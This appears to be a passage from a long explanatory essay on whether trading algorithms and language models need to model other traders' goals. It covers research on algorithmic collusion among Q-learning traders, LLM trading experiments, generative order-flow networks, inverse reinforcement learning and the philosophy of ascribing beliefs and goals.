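| 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| 9 | 6 | 15 | 81 | 54 |

Buying 8 each is the competitive equilibrium. A cartel would buy 6 each, but then either trader could earn more by buying 9. Buying 6 each also makes the price less accurate, because it closes half of the 24-cent gap instead of two thirds.

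Dou and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Average profits were above the competitive level whether noise trading was light or heavy, but for different reasons.

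### Reacting to the last price

With many bargain hunters and hardly any noise trading, the programs scored about 0.75, meaning they earned roughly 10 percent more than they would have under competition. They traded cautiously after the last price had moved moderately and aggressively after it had moved a lot. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and among people it works as a threat. If buying 9 contracts in the example sets off two rounds of competition, the cheat gains 9 cents at first and then loses 8 cents in each of those rounds.

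To test for such a strategy, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs' behavior had settled and then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. An order 0.25 percent as large as a program's typical order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. When Dou and colleagues stopped giving the programs the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

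The programs arrive at this strategy without inferring what the other one did. At first both place mostly random orders, and because aggressive orders earn the most against a random opponent, both start out aggressive. Against each other, aggressive orders earn little, so the estimates for those orders slowly fall. Eventually cautious orders have the higher estimate after a moderate price move. Once both programs trade cautiously after such moves, the next price move is also moderate, so the situation recurs and the good profits raise the estimate for cautious orders further. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimate, because the other program trades aggressively then too.

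Dou and colleagues describe this as pattern recognition rather than logical reasoning. A program's table holds only estimates of what the program's own orders will earn. It contains no price forecasts, so it isn't even a price model.

### Avoiding orders that once went wrong

When noise orders are about as large as the programs' own, the last price reveals little about what any trader did, and the programs don't learn price triggers. They still hold back, because bad luck and good luck affect their estimates differently.

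Suppose noise traders push the price 10 cents against the programs. An order for 9 contracts then earns 90 cents less than usual, while an order for 6 earns 60 cents less. A few such losses can push a program's profit estimate for the larger order below its estimate for the smaller one. The program then stops placing the larger order, so it rarely gets new results that would correct the estimate. Good luck can make an estimate too high, but the program then keeps placing that order until the estimate comes back down. Lasting errors are therefore mostly underestimates of the profit from large orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

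These mistakes don't average out, because a program that learns at a fixed rate gives old results less and less weight. With α at 0.01, an estimate is typically wrong by about 7 percent of the normal variation in profit from a single order. If noise typically moves the price by 10 cents, that error is about 6 cents for an order of 9 contracts. Against a rival who buys 6, an order of 9 earns only 4 cents more than an order of 7, so a program could easily rank the two wrongly.

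In this noisier market, each program earned about 54 a period, the same as in the quiet one, but part of the money came from noise traders, who lost 20 a period. Bargain hunters lost 88 a period, down from 108 in the quiet market.

When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the noisy market, both then carried on as before, but in the quiet market both traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual.

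| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Many bargain hunters and little noise | Heavy noise, or few bargain hunters |
| Response when a rival trades more | Aggressive trading | None |
| Effect of more noise on extra profit | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of more weight on the future | Raises it | Very little |
| Effect of more informed programs | Generally lowers it | Lowers it |

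Over-pruning is the only mechanism that appears when there are few bargain hunters, as in Kyle's original market. Informed traders in that market have to hide what they know from the market maker, so the price reflects mostly noise.

### Would the extra profit last?

Market selection should end over-pruning. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) noted that the shared bias is more likely to be profitable when all the traders use equally naive programs and none switches to a better one. In the example, a newcomer that buys 9 contracts against a rival's 6 earns 50% more than the rival, and the rival never responds. Wealth would move to the newcomer, and other traders would have to trade more aggressively or lose influence.

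Price triggers are better protected, because a program that trades more sets off aggressive trading that hurts it too. But they dominated only when the standard deviation of noise orders was below about 3 contracts, while the programs' own orders were typically around 100. A prediction market full of people betting for fun is unlikely to have so little noise.

Some of the criticism concerns the word "collusion", though nobody in this dispute thinks that the programs understood one another. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have neither an agreement nor intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by results. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain for a while at the others' expense by changing its strategy.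 *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that other researchers also warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion.

Researchers also dispute whether punishing rivals is what keeps prices high. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes an analysis in which high prices and apparent punishments both resulted from how programs explore and how slowly they learn, and neither caused the other. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, the extra profit vanished when the programs could no longer see the last price, which suggests that their reactions to it did matter. Other research supports the idea that learning errors can be enough to raise profits. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites studies in which Q-learning programs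 that could not learn to punish a rival still earned more than they would have under competition.

The results may not carry over to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of research on programs that set product prices, reports that Q-learning programs don't collude if they experiment enough. It also describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market.

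A firm would have to train its program in a simulation before using it on a live market, because 20 million periods would take 38 years at one trade a minute. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes a trading program that runs on Polymarket, points out that experiments on a live prediction market also cost real money.

### Traders that have read about people

Unlike reinforcement-learning traders, large language models can write about other traders' motives before they have made any trades. They learn by predicting text, and much of that text is about what people believe, want and do.

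In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put six language models from 2024 or earlier into a laboratory market in which people often produce bubbles. In each of 30 periods, a share paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, while cash earned 5 percent interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.70 is 5 percent of 14, so the share was worth 14 throughout.

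In markets of 20 identical traders, prices were typically 0.7 away from that value with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 5.1 with GPT-3.5. The average price in 19 markets of human traders was typically about 21 away. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, both much smaller than those people produced.

Henning and colleagues then ran three markets with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and a bubble formed in the third. Average final wealth ranged only from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had kept prices closest to 14 when trading with their own copies, came third and fifth. GPT-4o also had the smallest average error in forecasting the next price, but finished slightly behind GPT-3.5, which had the largest error. The ranking could be luck, because the differences are small and there were only three markets. The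 narrow range of final wealth does show that a trader gains little from knowing a share's value when most of the others know it too.

A more recent experiment rewards forecasts of other traders directly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six language models predict the price of an asset for 50 periods. The models' own predictions set the price:

price = (average prediction for the next period + 3) / 1.05,

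where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. But if five models predict 200 and the sixth predicts 60, the price is about 171. The sixth model then earns nothing, because the reward drops to zero once a prediction is wrong by 7 or more.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of its own copies. Five produced bubbles at least some of the time. Three others, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. When six different models shared a market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced them among their own copies.

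The most relevant test put one newcomer among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that follows trends and produces bubbles. The maximum reward was 1,300 a period.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's average reward | Average reward of the five Qwen copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Both newcomers began by predicting 60 and switched to following the trend when that failed. The models had to justify each prediction in writing. GPT-5 Mini wrote about blending the asset's value with the trend, and later about the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon wrote about how the other participants were making their predictions, predicted their next numbers, and used those predictions to choose its own. It also made the bubbles shorter and sharper.

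This is the best evidence so far that a language model can profit by modelling other traders, but a written justification may not describe the calculation that produced the number. The two newcomers also differ in many ways besides their reasoning about others, and one of these differences could explain the result by itself. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which wasn't in the instructions, so it had apparently learned about the original experiment, published in 2008, from its training data.

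Anyone who knows the formula can work out the average prediction from the price. If the price is 171.1, the average was 176.7. A model that had predicted 60 could then calculate that the other five had predicted 200 on average. By repeating this every period, it would build an accurate record of the others' behaviour, which it could extend without any idea of what they believed or wanted.

A cleaner test would use two copies of the same model, tell only one to think about the other participants, and give both the formula. It should also include a simple program that extends the recent trend, to see how much more either copy earns than the program.

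### Language models on prediction markets

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, could search the web, and decided whether to trade. All six lost money. The win rates are the percentages of positions that made a profit, given separately for positions held to resolution and positions sold early.

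| Model | Return | Trades | Win rate, held to resolution | Win rate, sold early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | 18.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 21.1% |

These returns date from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. Four newer models joined for the last three days, trading simulated money. Their results on Kalshi ranged from a loss of 4.1 percent to a gain of 1.2 percent, but three days is too short to draw conclusions from.

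The instructions suggested both holding contracts to resolution and reselling them early. Early sales generally earned less than positions held to resolution, and most models' early sales lost money on average. A model that was good at anticipating what other traders would do should have done well at reselling.

Part of that loss is the cost of trading. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. Someone who buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 4 percent, and doing this six times with a whole account would lose 22 percent, about as much as these models lost. All six models did worse than a trader who made no trades, but the trial didn't include a simple program for comparison, such as one that traded at random, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from bad forecasts and how much from trading costs.

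The models also had little opportunity in the trial to profit from insight into people. Depending on the model, 71 to 97 percent of the positions held to resolution were bets on the weather, which other traders can't influence.

For the last four weeks, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all available contracts. They lost only 1.1 percent on average. They may have found better bets, but they also traded much less. Grok 4.1 Fast didn't trade at all, and its return of zero was the best of the six.

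*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the live trial lacks. It replays recorded orders from four sets of Kalshi markets on cryptocurrency, weather and sports, and charges realistic fees. Arora and Malpani tested a program that trades at random, a small language model (GPT-4.1 nano), and a traditional rule that models only prices and bets that they will return to their recent average. They found that frequent trading without a good reason can do badly because of fees and losing bets, while rules that account for fees can stay competitive when prices swing a lot. In any replay, the recorded traders can't react to a newcomer's orders, so the test leaves out bluffing and anything else that depends on their response.

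*Beyond Forecasting* describes a program that uses a language model only to forecast events. Fixed rules determine which contracts to trade and how much to risk, and the language model can't override them. The paper cites the losses in Zhang and colleagues' trial as a reason for this separation. If the program succeeds, it will be because it forecasts events well and sizes its bets sensibly, neither of which requires a model of the other traders.

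### Models of people that no market selected

Strategic-looking behaviour in a market is weak evidence that the traders model one another. Two Q-learning programs that trade aggressively after every large price move might seem to be punishing each other, and an observer who assumed this would be able to predict what they do next, even though neither program represents the other. Experiments that take away a piece of information and see what changes provide better evidence.

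If language models took over most of the trading on Kalshi, most traders there would be able to reason about beliefs and goals, but this would not show that the market had rewarded that ability. The models would have learned it from text before they ever traded, and their developers would have paid for that training in order to sell a general-purpose product.

This also lowers the cost of modeling other traders' goals. A firm that builds a goal model from scratch has to recover the whole expense from its trading profits, while a firm that already uses a language model to forecast the news pays only for the extra computing needed to consider what other traders want. Goal models could then survive market selection even if they add very little profit.

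They could also disappear for reasons unrelated to their value, because selection acts on a trader's total profit. A language model that forecasts temperatures well will gain influence along with everything it knows about people, even if it never uses that knowledge to trade. Zhang and colleagues' models would likewise have lost influence on Kalshi, largely because they predicted the weather badly.

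## Whether predicting a trader requires ascribing goals to it

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have used another phone or other words, and the market would have treated it as the same order. Dennett argues that Martians who didn't notice this would be missing a real pattern, even though all their predictions were right.

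To find the pattern, they would have to take what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This is how a goal model works. In *The Intentional Stance*, which reprints the essay, he adds that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable in this way. A rival trader only needs to know how to forecast the broker, and can do that without deciding whether this claim about him is true.

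An exchange already does some of the grouping that the Martians fail to do. It records the price, size and time of the broker's order, but not the phone or the words used to place it. There is a similar pattern across a series of orders. A fund that wants to sell 10,000 shares by the close can split them into smaller orders in many ways. Someone who knows the fund's goal can predict that it will sell faster if most of the shares are still unsold at three o'clock, however it has traded so far.

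The claim that predicting a trader requires ascribing goals to it may mean that no other method works, that every other method takes more resources, or that every other method fails sooner when conditions change. The first version is the hardest to defend.

### Order flow without traders

Since 2023, researchers have trained neural networks to generate order flow one message at a time, much as language models generate text. Each message records a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The researchers turn each message into one or more tokens, and the network learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. To produce a possible future, the network generates a message and passes it to a simulated exchange, which updates the order book before the network generates the next message.

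| Network | Largest version | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| LOBS5 (2023) | 6.3 million parameters | 102 days of messages for each of two US stocks |
| MarS (2025) | 1.02 billion, for single orders | 32 billion tokens from Chinese stocks |
| TradeFM (2026) | 524 million | 10.7 billion tokens from over 9,000 US stocks |
| M3 (2026) | 1.27 billion | 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese stocks |

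Nagy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for End-to-End Limit Order Book Modelling*, trained one copy of the neural network LOBS5 on Alphabet's shares and another on Intel's. Each copy received the last 500 messages and the matching states of the order book. On days not used in training, its predictions of the next token were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 12,011. Price changes in its simulations correlated with the real ones at about 0.1 for Alphabet and 0.2 for Intel. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation, but LOBS5 was not trained specifically to forecast prices.

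*MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Microsoft that forecasts a price by simulating 128 possible futures and combining them. It predicted whether prices would rise, fall or stay level more accurately than DeepLOB, a network trained for that task, and the larger version of MarS did better than a smaller one. Li and colleagues also compared simulated and real gaps between buying and selling prices in a market manipulation case from the files of China's securities regulator. The distributions overlapped by 87 percent before and after the manipulation but by 83.5 percent during it, so a poor fit might help a regulator notice that somebody is behaving unusually.

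None of these networks receives a description of what any trader wants. TradeFM comes closest to modelling individuals, because Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained it partly on the orders of single participants. A yes-or-no input sets whether it continues the orders of one participant or of the whole market, but does not identify the participant or their goal.

### Adding an order that nobody placed

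A network might only be continuing familiar patterns, so researchers also insert a large order into a simulation and measure how the price responds. In real markets, the price change caused by a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as big moves the price about twice as far. MarS reproduced this relationship. In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the price change in their simulations grew with order size to the power 0.53 for purchases and 0.52 for sales, where an exact square root would give 0.5. In the *LOB-Bench* (2025) tests, one network reproduced most of the real price response to single events.

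In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five networks on five US stocks. They inserted 100 small purchases or sales, which made up a tenth of all market orders during the insertion period. A purchase raises the price partly by using up the cheapest offers. To separate this effect from the network's reaction, they repeated each simulation with the inserted orders hidden from the network. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the network received the orders.

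The networks therefore react to a stranger's orders, but too strongly. The powers ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and for shares in AMD, a chip maker, the inserted orders cost 4 to 17 times what real ones would. After a real order ends, the price change it caused typically shrinks to about two thirds of its peak and later to about half. None of the networks convincingly reproduced this reversal. In four of the five AMD simulations, the price kept moving in the order's direction after it ended.

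The lack of a goal model may not explain this. Prices recover partly because other traders think a large buyer has pushed them too high and want to profit by selling, and a forecaster who knew that would expect the recovery. But Nigmatulin and colleagues also tested a replay of recorded trading with a simple formula added, in which each push on the price fades at a fixed rate. The price of AMD fell back to 81 percent of its peak in that test, even though the formula doesn't represent traders. The researchers suspect that the networks' memory is too short. Three of the five networks trained on 500 messages at a time, while the simulated order in AMD lasted for about 40,000. The two with a 4,000-message window did no better, but that window is also far too short to cover the whole order.

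These errors matter to anyone training a trader in a simulator. Li and colleagues used MarS to train a program to buy a large quantity of shares in five minutes. In the simulator, the program at first paid 0.06 percent more than a good fixed schedule would have, and by the end of training it paid 0.02 to 0.06 percent less. If the simulated traders respond wrongly to large orders, the program may have learned a schedule that would lose money against real traders.

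A forecaster can predict a trader's orders moderately well even if nobody has built a representation of the trader's goals into it. Training might still have produced something inside the network that functions as one.

### Goals as a shorter description

A goal can take much less space to write down than the behaviour it explains. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that chose moves for the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is six words. To predict the next move from those six words, a forecaster still has to work out what a player who wants to win would do, which takes a great deal of skill or computing at go but only one division for the fund with 10,000 shares to sell.

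Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find such goals automatically. It starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it, the reverse of looking for behaviour that earns a given reward. Suppose a market maker who cares only about profit would cut its prices after a run of purchases 20 percent of the time, while one who also dislikes holding many contracts would do so 80 percent of the time. If a market maker cuts its prices after seven runs out of ten, its record is 256 times as likely under the second goal as under the first. Real applications compare far more goals and have to calculate the best behaviour for each.

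In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning that makes no assumption about the form of the reward. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) compares three methods on a model of an order book, where the researchers choose the true reward and can check each method's answer against it.

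Steve Yang and colleagues used the approach to identify high-frequency traders. *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies* (2012) reports more than 90 percent accuracy in distinguishing these traders from others in a simulated version of the E-mini futures market. *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (2015) uses real E-mini records to compare inferred rewards with summary statistics, such as how much each trader bought and held. Yang and colleagues argue that inferred rewards are more informative and robust than these statistics because the rewards describe what a trader values under different market conditions.

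This is some evidence that goals are useful, but a few averages are a weak baseline. The inferred rewards come from the same orders as the averages, and a network given the full sequence of orders might identify the traders just as well. Sorting traders into types is also easier than predicting what they will do next. And the inferred reward may not correspond to anything in the trader's head. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018), which infers traders' risk aversion from their trades, points out that traders may not know this figure or think in such terms.

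### When the rules change

The best argument for goal models comes from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a regularity in people's behaviour may disappear when the government changes its policy, because people chose that behaviour to suit the old policy. For example, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. But if a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it, and unemployment may not fall. Lucas concluded that economists should model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and work out the new behaviour from that.

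A market maker's response to a new fee shows how this works. Suppose it thinks a contract is worth 50 cents, and it offers to buy at some distance below 50 and to sell at the same distance above. At a distance of s cents, it trades 100 − 10s contracts a day on each side. It loses an average of 2 cents a contract to informed traders, so its daily profit on each side is

(s − 2) × (100 − 10s) cents.

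The exchange is now considering a fee of 2 cents a contract and a tax of half the market maker's profit.

| Distance from 50 | Profit with no charge | Profit with the fee | Profit with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| 6 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 7 | 150 | 90 | 75 |
| 8 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

With no fee, the market maker does best by quoting 6 away from the midpoint, buying at 44 and selling at 56. A behaviour model trained on its past quotes will still predict 44 and 56 once the fee applies. A goal model that assumes the market maker wants profit will correctly predict 43 and 57.

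As in the example from Kyle's model, the goal model's advantage mostly disappears once the new behaviour is on record. Its forecast is therefore useful mainly to someone who has to commit money beforehand, such as a firm deciding whether to enter the market. The goal model also relies on a behaviour model, because the figure of 100 − 10s describes customers' past behaviour. If the fee applied to customers too, they would trade less, and the forecast could be wrong for the reason Lucas gave.

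Defenders of behaviour models can reply that the model needed more varied data. If the exchange had once charged a 4-cent fee, the record would show the market maker quoting at a distance of 8. The model could then interpolate linearly between 6 with no fee and 8 with a 4-cent fee to predict 7 for a 2-cent fee, without referring to profit.

The tax is harder for the behaviour model. At the old quotes it costs the market maker 80 cents a day on each side, or 2 cents a contract, the same as the fee. A behaviour model that has learned how quotes vary with the cost per contract will predict a distance of 7 again. But a tax on profit takes the same share at every distance, so the most profitable distance is still 6, and the goal model predicts no change. A record that included some profit taxes would correct the behaviour model here as well. This reply always works if the record is varied enough,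 so the dispute is about how often traders face situations that no record covers, as in the counting argument about new games. Knowledge of the rules can also replace a record, as it did when Walverine matched ATTac's forecasts of hotel prices.

TradeFM offers some evidence on how well a behaviour model predicts trading under unfamiliar rules. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues trained it only on US stocks, then tested it in China, where prices may move by at most 10 percent a day, and in Japan, which uses a different kind of auction. Its predictions became only moderately worse. That is impressive, but the measure averages over every message, and a daily limit affects traders mainly on the rare days when a price gets close to it. The test also involved different traders who had long since adapted to their own rules, whereas Lucas's argument is about how the same people behave just after the rules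 change.

### Behaviour-reading and mind-reading

If both kinds of model can make the same forecast, it is hard to tell which one a forecaster is using. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in chimpanzees. In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food that a dominant one couldn't see. It may have understood what the dominant chimpanzee could see, or it may instead have learned that dominant animals go for food when nothing stands between them and it.

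Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in *Chimpanzee Minds* (2003) that more experiments of this kind could never settle the matter. A chimpanzee that reads minds has to work from what it observes, such as where another animal's face is pointing, and one with a rule that goes straight from that observation to the expected behaviour will make the same choices. They proposed letting a chimpanzee wear two head coverings of different colours, one that it can see through and one that it can't. It would then choose which of two people to beg from, each wearing one of the coverings. Because it has never watched anybody behave in these coverings, it could rely only on its own experience of seeing or not seeing.

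Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related experiment with great apes in 2019. Apes that had been unable to see through a new kind of screen expected a person behind it to miss an object being moved and to look for it in the old place, while apes that had been able to see through the screen did not. Sceptics can still say that the apes learned a rule about screens from their own failure to see through one and applied it to the person.

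A trading program could face a similar test. It might learn that its own price data arrive late whenever a certain flag is on. To pass, it should expect a rival to quote out-of-date prices the first time the flag appears beside the rival's name. As with the apes, a rule like "quotes with this flag are out of date" would be enough to pass. But the program would have to apply what it learned from its own data to another trader, which it couldn't do with only a table of rivals' past behaviour.

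### Scoring the two explanations

Orseau and colleagues calculate whether the path of a triangle moving around a grid is better explained by treating the triangle as a "device" or as an "agent". The grid contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is a table that gives a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is now in front of it. The agent explanation is that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Both allow for some mistakes. Each explanation assigns a probability to the whole path, and if the two start out equally credible, Bayes' rule favours the one that assigned the higher probability.

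The table shows their scores, the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score is better, and a difference of 2.3 means one explanation made the path ten times as likely as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
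| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The score of 30.3 comes from an agent explanation that allows the triangle's goal to change. With a fixed goal, the score is 92.1, and the device explanation does much better. The result therefore depends on which goals the experimenter thought to include. A trader with an unusual goal could look like a machine to someone who considered only profit as a goal.

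Whether predicting a trader requires ascribing goals to it also depends on how varied its situations are. While the market maker in the earlier example faces no charge, "always quote 44 and 56" explains its quotes as well as any goal does. But suppose that whenever the exchange introduces a new rule, a table of reactions gives each of ten possible quotes a 10 percent chance, while the goal of profit gives a 90 percent chance to the quote the trader actually makes. After three new rules, the trader's quotes are 729 times as likely under the goal as under the table.

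The test classifies behaviour but can't show how a system produces it. AlphaGo's network can choose a strong move without looking ahead, yet its play is easiest to explain by ascribing to it the goal of winning. Similarly, a forecaster's predictions might fit a theory of its rivals' goals even if it has only memorised a very large number of cases.

### What a trained trader would have to show

Researchers can also look inside the forecaster. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) examined a network with 8.2 million parameters that they had trained on messages about eight large US stocks. A simple formula applied to the numbers in the network's memory captured 59 percent of the variation in the recent balance of buying and selling pressure, compared with 1 percent for an untrained copy. As they altered the memory from heavy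 selling to heavy buying, the probability the network gave to the next message being a buy rose from 0.42 to 0.61.

The network therefore tracks buying pressure and uses it to make predictions. Buying pressure is a fact about orders, so a behaviour model could contain it. Mohl and colleagues looked for this and other market statistics, but not for anything that traders want. They also found that changing a network's forecast may not change the prices it later generates. When they altered the network's memory to indicate turbulent prices, its forecast of the next price became much less certain, but the prices it then generated were no more turbulent.

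The same method could reveal a goal model if the experimenter knew the rivals' goals. A program could trade in a simulated market against two market makers, one that seeks profit and one that is instructed always to quote 6 cents either side of 50. Both quote 44 and 56 when there is no charge. The program can learn the difference between them by watching them on other contracts, where only the first widens its quotes when informed traders become more common. The exchange then introduces the 2-cent fee and later replaces it with the profit tax.

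A program with a goal model should predict that only the first market maker will change its quotes under the fee, and that neither will under the tax. It must get both predictions right, because a program that had learned only that the first market maker widens its quotes when its costs rise would be right about the fee but wrong about the tax. The experimenter must also be sure that the program's training data never mentioned a profit tax. That rules out most language models, since their training data probably included an economics textbook that describes one.

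Next, the experimenter would look for the part of the program's memory that distinguishes the two market makers, and swap its contents. The program should then predict that the second market maker will move under the fee and the first will stay put, and its forecasts for the tax should not change. If the swap changed forecasts only in situations from the training data, the program would have stored a separate list of habits for each market maker.

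A program that passed might still gain nothing from its goal model. To find out, the experimenter would have to disable that part of the memory, let the program keep trading, and compare any fall in its profits with what the goal model costs to run.
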